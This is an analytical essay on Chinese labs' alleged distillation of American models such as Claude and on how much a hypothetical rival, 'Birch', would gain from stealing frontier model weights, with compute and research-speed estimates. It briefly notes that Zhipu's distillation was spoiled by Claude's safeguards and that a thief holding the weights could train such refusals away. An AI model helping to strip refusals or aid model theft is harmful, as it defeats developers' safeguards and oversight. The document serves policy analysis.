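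The agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because a company may send a model millions of requests simply because they are cheap. We can infer from its effort that it expects some benefit, but not how good its model would have been without distillation. The agencies also say distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but don't say by how much.

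The section on DeepSeek has a more specific problem with its dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025. Only three of the twelve were available by then: GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini", which presumably means GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after the period the agencies give.

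The most likely explanation is that "R1 and V3" means two families of models. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and several updates to V3 later that year, and it could have used the newer American models for those. If so, most of the list makes sense and only the end date is wrong. But then we learn very little from the list about the original R1. OpenAI's o1, the obvious model to train a reasoning model on in late 2024, isn't on it, although OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning around the time R1 came out.

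The list for Moonshot also has oddities. It includes GPT-OSS-20B, which anyone may download and train on, and it seems to name one Google image model twice, once by its nickname. None of this makes the main accusation false, but it makes the advisory a poor guide to which teacher model mattered to which student model. Estimating the value of a stolen model would require that information.

### Did Claude Fable 5 help to train Kimi K3?

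The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had made the accusation in July, Chow reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Several researchers objected at the time that no public evidence supported it, Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026).

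Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied to Kratsios that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days.

The joke leaves out that Fable was already available before 12 June, when the US Commerce Department restricted it and Anthropic switched it off worldwide, as Freifeld reported. Xia's date is probably when Anthropic restored access. Moonshot could therefore have collected data from Fable at least five weeks before K3's release, though not continuously.

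Five weeks is still far too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, so pre-training must have been finished, or nearly so, before Moonshot could have had much data from Fable. But fine-tuning uses far less data and comes late, so Moonshot could have used a batch of Fable's solutions in one of the last rounds. Lambert thinks that, given the timeline, Fable likely had no impact on K3 as a teacher, but could help later models. That seems right for K3's general abilities. The agencies' claim might still be literally true if Moonshot added some Fable data at the end, but nobody outside the company can say whether it made a noticeable difference without knowing how much was added.

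Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the overview of its September findings, says that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models, but doesn't name the company in that passage. It could be Moonshot, but it could also be Zhipu, which tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results.

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with other companies, said in July that K3's improvement came from original changes to the architecture, not from distilling existing models, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. Moonshot says the new design makes K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. Huang added that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, needs half as much text as older methods to achieve the same result. Even Dean Ball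 of OpenAI, who attacked K3 for other reasons, conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

If Moonshot's figures are right, its better architecture and optimiser are a large part of the explanation. But they don't rule out distillation, because they mainly make pre-training cheaper. Answers from Claude would mainly help in post-training, so a sensible company would want both.

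### How much computing power does distillation save?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up with them. It concludes, with low confidence, that distillation probably reduces the computing power needed several-fold, but not tenfold.

Some of the evidence comes from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's reasoning. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME (a maths contest), MATH (mostly easier contest problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The second column gives the number of weights each model uses per token.

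| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA scores, and at least a hundred times less than ordinary models with the same MATH scores. Epoch AI finds the gap between the two figures suspicious.

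The table suggests one reason. The 7-billion-weight student is only 4.5 points behind its teacher on MATH, but 22 points behind on GPQA and 24 on AIME. MATH is easy enough for R1 that even a much weaker model can score close to it, so the MATH result makes the student look like a better copy than it is. A company that wants a successor with broad abilities should expect a gap closer to the 22 points on GPQA, or larger.

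Broader comparisons also point to a several-fold saving. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The first comparison measures tokens and the second measures weights, and it isn't clear how either converts into computing power.

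Epoch AI gives four caveats:

- A student much smaller than its teacher loses a lot, and Epoch AI would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller could keep the same range of skills.
- Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts.
- The leading labs can keep their best models to themselves.
- Strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning as well.

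Birch would escape the third by stealing a model that its developer hadn't released, but not the others.

The R1 students and the mini models are better evidence about Birch than about Moonshot. DeepSeek and OpenAI were distilling their own models, so they could read all of the teacher's reasoning and use it as much as they liked, while a company that distils a competitor's model has more limited access.

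But Epoch AI compares distillation with no distillation, and Birch could distil its fallback model even if the theft failed. The stolen model would therefore add less than the several-fold saving.

Saving computing power also doesn't necessarily save time. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. So whatever they have gained from Claude's outputs, they still have to search for a training recipe.

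### Did they collect enough data to matter?

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated how many tokens were in the exchanges alleged in February. If each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's.

This many tokens is plenty for fine-tuning. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into another model. It also estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion in R1's own supervised fine-tuning, a figure that CNAS cites to show how large the campaigns were. Lambert's team at the Allen Institute used 20 billion for Olmo 3 and would have considered ten times as many very reasonable. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were at the short end of Lambert's range, about 10,000 tokens each, and MiniMax threw away nine-tenths of them, it would still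 have 13 billion tokens.

At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's February total of 150,000 exchanges comes to only 1.5 billion to 3.75 billion tokens, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. That was a fair judgement at the time, but Anthropic has since counted about 80 times as many exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. If the July exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they come to between 120 billion and 300 billion tokens.

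By the same method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens, approaching the size of a pre-training dataset, but this almost certainly overstates the amount of useful training data. In a long coding session, each new request usually repeats all the earlier text, so the same text is counted many times. And when a company has Claude check or clean a document, most of the tokens are ones the company already had. Lambert describes most distillation as this kind of work, which uses a great many tokens to produce a few good ones.

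So the companies probably weren't short of data from Claude, though an amount that can teach a small model to reason on maths problems may not be enough to build a frontier successor. Lambert warns that quantity is also a crude measure, because adding a teacher's outputs to an existing training recipe sometimes makes the student model worse for reasons that are hard to predict.

### What does the distilled data contribute?

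CNAS argues that Chinese AI companies must be gaining a lot from distillation, or training on rivals' outputs. These companies have skilled engineers and compete in one of China's harshest markets, so CNAS thinks it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to put so much effort into something that didn't work. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer who seemed to confirm that distillation is widespread. CNAS thinks the weakness of China's training-data industry is further evidence that the gains are large.

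The point about incentives is a good argument that distillation is worth its cost, but a poor one that the benefit is large, since the cost may be quite low. In a June 2026 blog post, Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, says that his company also prefers to learn from models because paying human experts is much more expensive, slow and annoying. On his account, American labs pay experts to write out their reasoning, and Chinese labs get much the same reasoning from the American labs' models. If Chinese labs lost access to Claude, they could hire experts themselves.

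Millidge's main argument is that distilled reasoning mostly gives the student model a starting point, and that the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At that stage the student has to learn from its own attempts. Training on another model's attempts is no substitute and can do harm, because they don't reflect what the student would have tried.

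The student still has to be able to solve some problems at the outset, but Millidge says it can reach that point without a stronger teacher, by training on its own successful attempts. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes an even simpler approach, in which DeepSeek trained one reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only been pre-trained. This worked, though the result was a bit odd and the method was less efficient.

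Lambert reaches a similar conclusion from experience with open models. He thinks distilled data is most useful when a company moves into a new area. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A first batch of solutions from a frontier model could get a student model started there, but the student would still need a great deal of work to come close to a model like K3. Fine-tuning now provides a smaller share of a model's final performance than it used to, so Lambert expects distillation to keep mattering less. He wouldn't call it a crucial factor in what Chinese labs can do in post-training, and doubts that anyone could easily express its effect in months.

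Both have some stake in this, because they build models and train them on other models' outputs. Still, their account of how training works fits the experiments on synthetic data better than the agencies' talk of a core does. A student model that has caught up with its teacher learns little from more of the teacher's answers.

Millidge's argument has a gap, however. He says the real difficulties in reinforcement learning are getting varied practice environments that the student can't cheat and getting reliable scores. Zhipu allegedly used Claude for both, having it write tasks and tests and judge outputs. Claude's answers may be only a starting point, but its help with building the training could matter at every later stage. How much it matters depends on whether an open model could have done the job nearly as well, and for many tasks it probably could.

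The blog Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects) argues that independent labs such as DeepSeek and MiniMax turn to distillation because they lack data, while labs inside big technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. Its author had visited most of the leading Chinese labs, and one team said it had tried local data suppliers but found the quality too poor to be worth the money. The blog predicts that cutting off distillation would set some labs back temporarily and matter little to the rest.

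Anthropic's later findings don't fit the first half of this very well. The largest campaign it has reported is Alibaba's, and Xiaomi is a big company too. Perhaps data from shoppers and phone users does little to teach a model to write software. If so, even a rival with lots of its own data could find uses for a stolen model.

### Why nobody has run the decisive comparison

The decisive comparison is between the two training runs that CNAS describes, one with the distilled data and one without. An outside analyst can't get the three things needed to make it: the company's model from before the distilled data was added, the rest of its training data, and the distilled data itself, which is scattered across the American companies that served the requests. The comparison would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that could pass a billion by 2027.

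Only the accused companies have everything needed to run this test. They have probably run small versions of it, because any competent lab tries a new source of data on a small model before using it on a large one. But a company that found a large benefit would confirm the accusations by publishing the result, and one that found no benefit would have little reason to pay for a full-scale test.

The first campaigns mostly collected reasoning, and the later ones also used Claude for cleaning, grading and writing tasks. A result for one of these uses wouldn't apply to the others, so even a perfect experiment would go out of date as the campaigns change.

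Indirect comparisons have the same problem. Chinese models have been closer to American ones on software benchmarks than on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, a test of unfamiliar visual patterns. CNAS says one would expect this if the Chinese models had learned from Claude, since coding skill may be easier to extract. But the gap is equally consistent with Chinese companies putting their limited resources into software because customers pay for it.

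The size of the overall gap is also weak evidence of how much distillation helps. Just Security puts the gap at about seven months on average since 2023, and Epoch AI thought in April that it hadn't changed much. If distillation had begun to make a big difference in late 2024, the gap should have shrunk unless something else was widening it. A growing chip shortage might have done that, but Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the difference in computing power hadn't changed much either. The steady gap is therefore slight evidence against the largest claims for distillation, though American labs were also training on their own models' outputs throughout and may have gained just as much.

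### What having the weights would change

A company that distils a competitor's model can use only the outputs the competitor releases. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before showing it, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. The American agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Neither measure would affect Birch, which could also train away refusals like the ones that stopped Zhipu.

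When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June, every company relying on them lost access, but a thief with copies of the models could have kept using them.

Stolen weights would add most if the model is unreleased, because outsiders can't distil it. The campaigns suggest that a determined company can get much of the benefit of a model already on sale without stealing the weights.

The distillers' main advantage over a thief is still that they run the model on the developer's chips. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba was allegedly getting nearly 3 million exchanges a day. On Lambert's assumptions about length, that is 30 billion to 75 billion tokens a day, or roughly 350,000 to 870,000 every second. To match that volume with a stolen model, Birch would have to process all those tokens on chips that it also needs for training.

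## How much computing power does a stolen model use up?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, can handle roughly 0.8 million tokens an hour, or about 220 a second. At that rate, Birch would need about 1,600 to 3,900 H100s running day and night to match Alibaba's alleged peak, which required none of Alibaba's own chips. The true number is probably lower, since a lot of that traffic would have been text for Claude to read, which takes less chip time than writing.

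Birch would have to take those chips away from its experiments and training, which paid access would avoid, as CNAS notes. An open fallback model would also use Birch's chips, though fewer if it's smaller. So the computing power needed to run the stolen model matters most for a rival that could have paid for access instead.

### What one token costs

When a language model reads or writes a token, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight:

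operations = 2 × active weights × tokens

The rule counts only the active weights, meaning those the model uses for a given token. Many large models are divided into parts and use only a few of them at a time. The rule leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the ones before it, so it underestimates the total for very long texts.

Training on a token takes about 6 operations per weight, three times as many as writing one, because the chip also has to calculate how to adjust each weight. If the teacher and the student are the same size, the teacher therefore uses about a third as many operations to write a token as the student uses to learn from it.

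### A budget for Birch

Frontier developers mostly keep the sizes of their models secret, so suppose the stolen model has 200 billion active weights. Each token then requires 4×10^11 operations. Suppose also that the successor's final training run takes 10^26 operations, 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

Birch describes four uses for the stolen model. The largest is running 10,000 agents that each write 50 tokens a second for six months, or about 7.9 trillion tokens in total.

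| Job | Operations | Share of the final run | Share if writing uses chips a quarter as efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 100 billion tokens of reasoning examples | 4×10^22 | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| Grading 300 billion tokens of attempts | 1.2×10^23 | 0.12% | 0.5% |
| Rewriting 5 trillion tokens of web text | 2×10^24 | 2% | 8% |
| Running 10,000 agents for six months | 3.2×10^24 | 3.2% | 12.6% |
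| All four | 5.3×10^24 | 5.3% | 21% |

The last column is there because the number of operations is a poor guide to chip time. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip must fetch the active weights from its memory. Serving many requests together lets them share each fetch, but the chip still spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. In training, the whole text is already available, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it fetches the weights.

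*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pre-training gets 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed. For reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time writing attempts, it gives 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip does between about a fifth and a half as much work in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. A quarter is a reasonable guess, though it's probably too low for grading, which is mostly reading.

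As a rough check, ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour implies that the agents would need about 2,250 H100s for six months, or 9.9 million chip-hours. The final run would need 80 million to 190 million chip-hours at Denain and Wu's efficiencies, so the agents would use 5% to 12% as much chip time as the run. The table's figure of 12.6% is around the top of that range. But ChinaTalk's rate isn't for a model of any particular size, so neither estimate is very reliable beyond its first digit.

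### Cheap jobs and expensive ones

Generating fine-tuning data takes little computing power. At ChinaTalk's rate, 100 billion tokens of reasoning would take 125,000 chip-hours and cost less than $400,000 at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. Even if the stolen model wrote 16 solutions for every one Birch kept, generating the data would take only 2.6% as much chip time as the final run.

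A smaller teacher wouldn't necessarily use less computing power. In the earlier example, the fallback model needed 22 times as many attempts as the stolen one, so it would use more computing power in total unless each attempt took at most 1/22 as much.

Grading takes just as little computing power when the attempts are short. The 300 billion tokens in the table would cover 10 million attempts of 30,000 tokens each. But a frontier grader is most useful on much longer tasks. If each attempt ran to 10 million tokens, as in CNAS's example, 300 billion tokens would cover only 30,000 attempts. Grading a million attempts of that length would take 4% as many operations as the final run, and up to 16% as much chip time.

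Still, Birch's own student has to write every token that the grader reads. If the two models are the same size, the grader should use less chip time than the student, unless it reasons at length before giving a score. So if Birch has enough chips for reinforcement learning on very long tasks, it probably has enough to have the stolen model grade them. Lambert's doubt that anyone could afford to run Claude Fable on so many attempts applies more to a customer, who pays the developer's price for each token.

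Rewriting takes a lot of computing power because there is so much text. If generating text uses chips a quarter as efficiently as training does, the stolen model takes a third more chip time to write a token than a student model of the same size takes to learn from it. The table slightly understates the computing power needed because it leaves out reading the original pages.

But Birch has little reason to use the stolen model for this job, since small open models do it about as well. A model with 1 billion weights could write all 5 trillion tokens using 10^22 operations, 1/200 as many as the stolen model would use. Birch could save the stolen model for text that needs real problem-solving, and a trillion tokens of that would take 1.6% as much chip time as the final run.

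The remaining use of chip time is running the agents. It grows with their number and has no natural limit, because there is always more engineering to do. With 100,000 agents, Birch would spend more chip time on them in six months than on the final run. Agents also use much more chip time relative to training when the run is smaller. If the successor needed only as many operations as R1 did, the original 10,000 agents would use about three times as much chip time as its training.

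### What labs spend their chips on

The final training run uses only a small part of an AI company's computing power, though it is a convenient measure. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Zhipu, two Chinese companies whose spending became public when they went on the stock market. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

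If Birch divided its computing power in the same way and made one final run of 10^26 operations, the four jobs in the table would use roughly 2% to 5% of its research computing budget. That is a small share for a model that makes the rest of the budget noticeably more productive.

Serving customers also takes a large share of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving users. A company with many customers could move some of those chips to the stolen model, but it would then serve customers more slowly or lose sales.

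In theory, a company behind the frontier needs fewer experiments because it can copy what already works, so it would spend a larger share of its research budget on final runs. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax fits this pattern and Zhipu doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on their uncertain estimate for one video model, and without its video models it would be about 12%, much like the others. Stolen weights don't come with the training recipe, so Birch should expect to spend most of its research budget on experiments too.

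Some real companies could not afford a budget like Birch's, however. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025. At Denain and Wu's prices, that would rent between 5,400 and 10,700 chips for the whole year. Even with all of them, MiniMax might not have been able to complete a run of 10^26 operations in that year, and 10,000 agents would have used between a fifth and two-fifths of the chips.

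### The gap between American and Chinese labs

The same 10,000 agents would occupy about 0.1% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimates for Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's Superintelligence Labs are 1.6 million, 1.2 million and 1 million. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

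All of China may have had only slightly more computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of around 2 million, but this number is very rough because the smuggling figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A separate estimate, based on customs records, is that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

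The gap between individual companies can be larger than the gap between countries. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

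Whether the gap widens depends a lot on American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the chips installed in the US with those available to Chinese firms, including chips they rent abroad. If the US government lets Chinese companies keep renting through American cloud providers, Rhodium projects that the US will have 7 times as much computing power in 2027 and 3 to 5 times as much by 2030. If the government cracks down on renting and smuggling and stops licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, the projected gap is 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it could be 5 to 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

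Part of the crackdown has begun. In November, the US Commerce Department closed the loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. That month, Tencent said its next model would be late, and an analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* blamed the chip controls for delays across the industry.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American labs are also making it harder to train on their models' outputs. Losing paid access to those models would make a stolen one more valuable to a Chinese rival, since training on outputs would be a worse alternative to theft. But losing rented chips would reduce the stolen model's value by leaving the rival less computing power to run it.

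### More ideas than chips

The 2% to 5% estimate counts the chips that run the agents but not the chips that run their experiments, and the experiments can easily use more computing power than the agents. At ChinaTalk's rate, an agent writing 50 tokens a second needs less than a quarter of an H100. If it keeps one H100 busy with experiments, those experiments use over four times as much chip time as the agent does.

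Suppose Birch has 8,000 chips for research, and a typical experiment needs 80 of them for a day. Birch can run 100 experiments a day, and its staff already come up with 90 worth running. It then starts 10,000 agents, which could prepare another 1,000 a day. But the agents occupy 2,250 chips, leaving enough for only about 72 experiments a day, fewer than the 90 Birch ran before the theft.

A competitor with the same staff and ten times as many chips would go from 90 experiments a day to about 970 with the same agents. The model is worth far more to the competitor because it was short of people to prepare experiments, while Birch was short of chips to run them on. Similarly, Epoch AI thinks the gap in capabilities between the leading labs and their competitors could widen even if the gap in chips stays the same, because the leading labs can run more copies of the best models.

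AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion piece to the *AI 2027* scenario, applies this kind of reasoning to whole countries. In the scenario, China steals American models and research secrets but stays 3 to 6 months behind through 2028, and the piece attributes the lag to computing power. This is the forecasters' judgement rather than evidence, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

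Birch's obvious remedy is to run fewer agents. With 1,000 of them preparing another 100 experiments a day, it gives up only 225 chips and can run 97 experiments. That is only seven more than before, so most of the value would have to come from better experiments rather than more of them. If the stolen model chose experiments as efficiently for Birch as Opus 5.5 did in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Birch could learn more from even 72 a day than from the old 90.

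Agents can also get more work out of the same chips. Denain and Wu point out that research wastes a lot of chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. An agent can notice a crashed run at three in the morning, fix the bug and restart the run. If agents recovered a tenth of the time on Birch's 8,000 chips, the recovered time would be enough to run about 3,500 agents.

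## How much sooner would the rival's next model be ready?

The number of months a stolen model saves depends on how much of Birch's research consists of people working and how much of people waiting for chips. Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula from Redwood Research, which Kwa uses to turn researcher uplift into a research speed, covers both:

research speed = (labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

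Labour acceleration is researcher uplift in Greenblatt's strict sense, in which AI makes everyone faster at every task. Both quantities are multiples of what the company started with, so a company with no AI help and its original chips has a research speed of 1.

### Why doubling the labour doesn't double the speed

Greenblatt assumes that research would go twice as fast if a company's staff worked twice as fast and had twice as much computing power for experiments. That is why the two exponents add up to 1. If only the staff speed up, research goes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. They prepare each experiment in half the time, but it takes just as long to run. They can use some of the wait to plan the next one or study old results, so research still speeds up, but by less than double.

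The formula applies to making people work faster, and Greenblatt considers adding people much less useful. Extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, and some valuable research is hard to divide up (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). So a company that starts ten AI agents for each employee doesn't get a labour acceleration of ten.

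### A worked schedule

In this illustration, Birch's successor needs nine months of research with the fallback model's help, then a three-month training run that AI help doesn't shorten. That length is realistic because Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or longer. The fallback model gives Birch an uplift of 2.0 and the stolen model gives 2.8. I chose these numbers for the example, though Kwa's formula also gave about 2.8 for Anthropic in mid-2026.

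If Birch's chips stay the same, only the ratio of the two uplifts matters:

speed-up = (2.8 ÷ 2.0)^0.55 ≈ 1.20

research time = 9 ÷ 1.20 = 7.5 months

The theft saves about 1.5 months, so the successor is ready after 10.5 months instead of 12. For Birch's research to go nearly 50% faster, as China's does in the *AI 2027* scenario, its staff would have to work about twice as fast with the stolen model as with the fallback.

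Birch could also keep the original date and aim for a better model. It would then fit 10.8 months' worth of research into nine months, though the last 1.8 months' worth would probably achieve less than the first 1.8, because researchers tend to try their best ideas early. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to bigger training runs, so a theft that makes research 20% faster makes overall progress only about 14% faster. Similarly, Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes AI progress about 1.2 times as fast.

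If Birch had no AI help before the theft and its staff needed nine months to do the research unaided, the speed-up would be 2.8^0.55, or 1.76. The research would then take 5.1 months, so the theft would appear to save 3.9 months, more than twice the saving when the fallback model is taken into account.

So far the stolen model has run for free. If it takes 20% of Birch's research compute, the experiments have to make do with 80%:

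speed-up = 1.4^0.55 × 0.8^0.45 ≈ 1.09

The saving falls from 1.5 months to about 0.7. If the model takes more than about a third of the research compute, the theft slows Birch down. At 5%, the top of the range estimated earlier for Birch's four uses of the stolen model, the saving is still 1.3 months. But the 10,000 agents that occupied 2,250 of Birch's 8,000 research chips would leave a saving of only about ten days. (These are the chips the stolen model needs beyond what the fallback would have used.)

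Nobody outside the labs knows what share is normal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no public data on how much labs spend on running models for research. It quotes OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but it could be large now.

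### Which assumptions matter most

Each row below changes one assumption in the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Research speed-up | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| The stolen model takes 20% of research compute | 1.09 | 0.7 |
| An open model catches up after four months | 1.20 for four months, then none | 0.7 |
| The labour exponent is 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| The labour exponent is 0.7 | 1.27 | 1.9 |
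| The stolen model's uplift is 3.6 | 1.38 | 2.5 |
| The stolen model's uplift is 20 | 3.55 | 6.5 |

The time saved depends most on the gap between the stolen model and the fallback. An uplift of 3.6 from the stolen model is 1.8 times the fallback's, the same ratio that METR's pilot found between two Claude models on one task. Even a gap that large adds only a month to the time saved.

An uplift of 20 represents a stolen model that automates most research. Greenblatt trusts the formula for increases of up to about 30 times, so it might still apply. Birch would then need 2.5 months for research and the same three months for the run, making the run the longer of the two. A stolen model twice as good would save less than another month. Birch would gain more by shortening or avoiding the run, for example by continuing to improve the same model through post-training, an option Chan and colleagues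 mention.

Today's models are some way from this, though they are getting closer quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how a lab might pace its progress, assumes in one scenario that research goes ten times as fast with AI that outdoes top experts as with AI that automates coding, on the same chips. Under that assumption, the theft would save 8.1 months if the stolen model were the first kind and the fallback the second. Forecasters have been much more cautious. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small survey from August 2025, eight experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Ten superforecasters, people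 with excellent forecasting records, gave 8%, or 18% if AI beat human researchers at month-long projects.

The exponent matters less, and 0.55 may slightly overstate the thief's gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gets a labour exponent of 0.7 from labour's share of research spending in general, but AI labs spend unusually heavily on chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's exponent equals its share of spending in a company that spends efficiently. They also cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. A labour exponent of one-third would cut Birch's saving to about one month.

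A guess by one researcher on Google's Gemini team supports this. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the researcher thought ten times as much compute would make the Gemini programme maybe five times as fast. That implies a compute exponent of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for labour. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a compute exponent of 0.5 as its example, close to Greenblatt's 0.45.

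Open models will also improve while Birch is working. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If Birch could download an equally good model four months after the theft, the stolen model would no longer speed up its research, and Birch would keep only the 0.7 months it had already saved. The advantage should last longer if the stolen model was well ahead of anything on sale.

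All these savings grow with the length of the research. A speed-up of 1.20 saves about a sixth of the research time, so a project with 18 months of research would save three months.

### Adding better data without counting it twice

The formula leaves out training data generated by the stolen model, which can reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces it several-fold, but the theft would save Birch less than that, because Birch would get part of the saving from its fallback model anyway.

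Suppose the training run would take six months without any distillation, three months with the fallback's data, and 2.4 months with the stolen model's data. The better data then saves 0.6 months, and the theft as a whole saves about 2.1. There is no good evidence for the 0.6 figure. It could be close to zero, as might be suggested by the tiny difference between models trained on GPT-4o's output and those trained on a much weaker model's. Birch also saves this time only if the data lets it do less pre-training, and much of the stolen model's output would go into the shorter stages afterwards.

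The easiest way to count the data twice is through the uplift. Chan and colleagues list better synthetic data, alongside better algorithms, among the advances that research produces, so some of Birch's nine months of research would go into making better data. Suppose one of those months was for writing and checking reasoning examples that the stolen model can now supply. The remaining eight months of research would take 6.6 months at the new speed, so the theft would save about 2.4 months instead of 1.5.

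However, if Birch's staff were asked how much faster the stolen model makes them, they might well include the time it saves them on those examples. The uplift of 2.8 would then already cover that month, and removing the month from the schedule as well would count it twice. One way to avoid this is to count as uplift only the help with work that staff would otherwise do themselves, and to account separately for the effect of the data's quality on the training run. Birch also has to choose whether to use any computing power it saves to finish the run early or to train for the full three months and get a better model.

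### Can researchers replace chips?

Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is exactly 1 in Greenblatt's formula. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company with plenty of labour can do research with little compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research.

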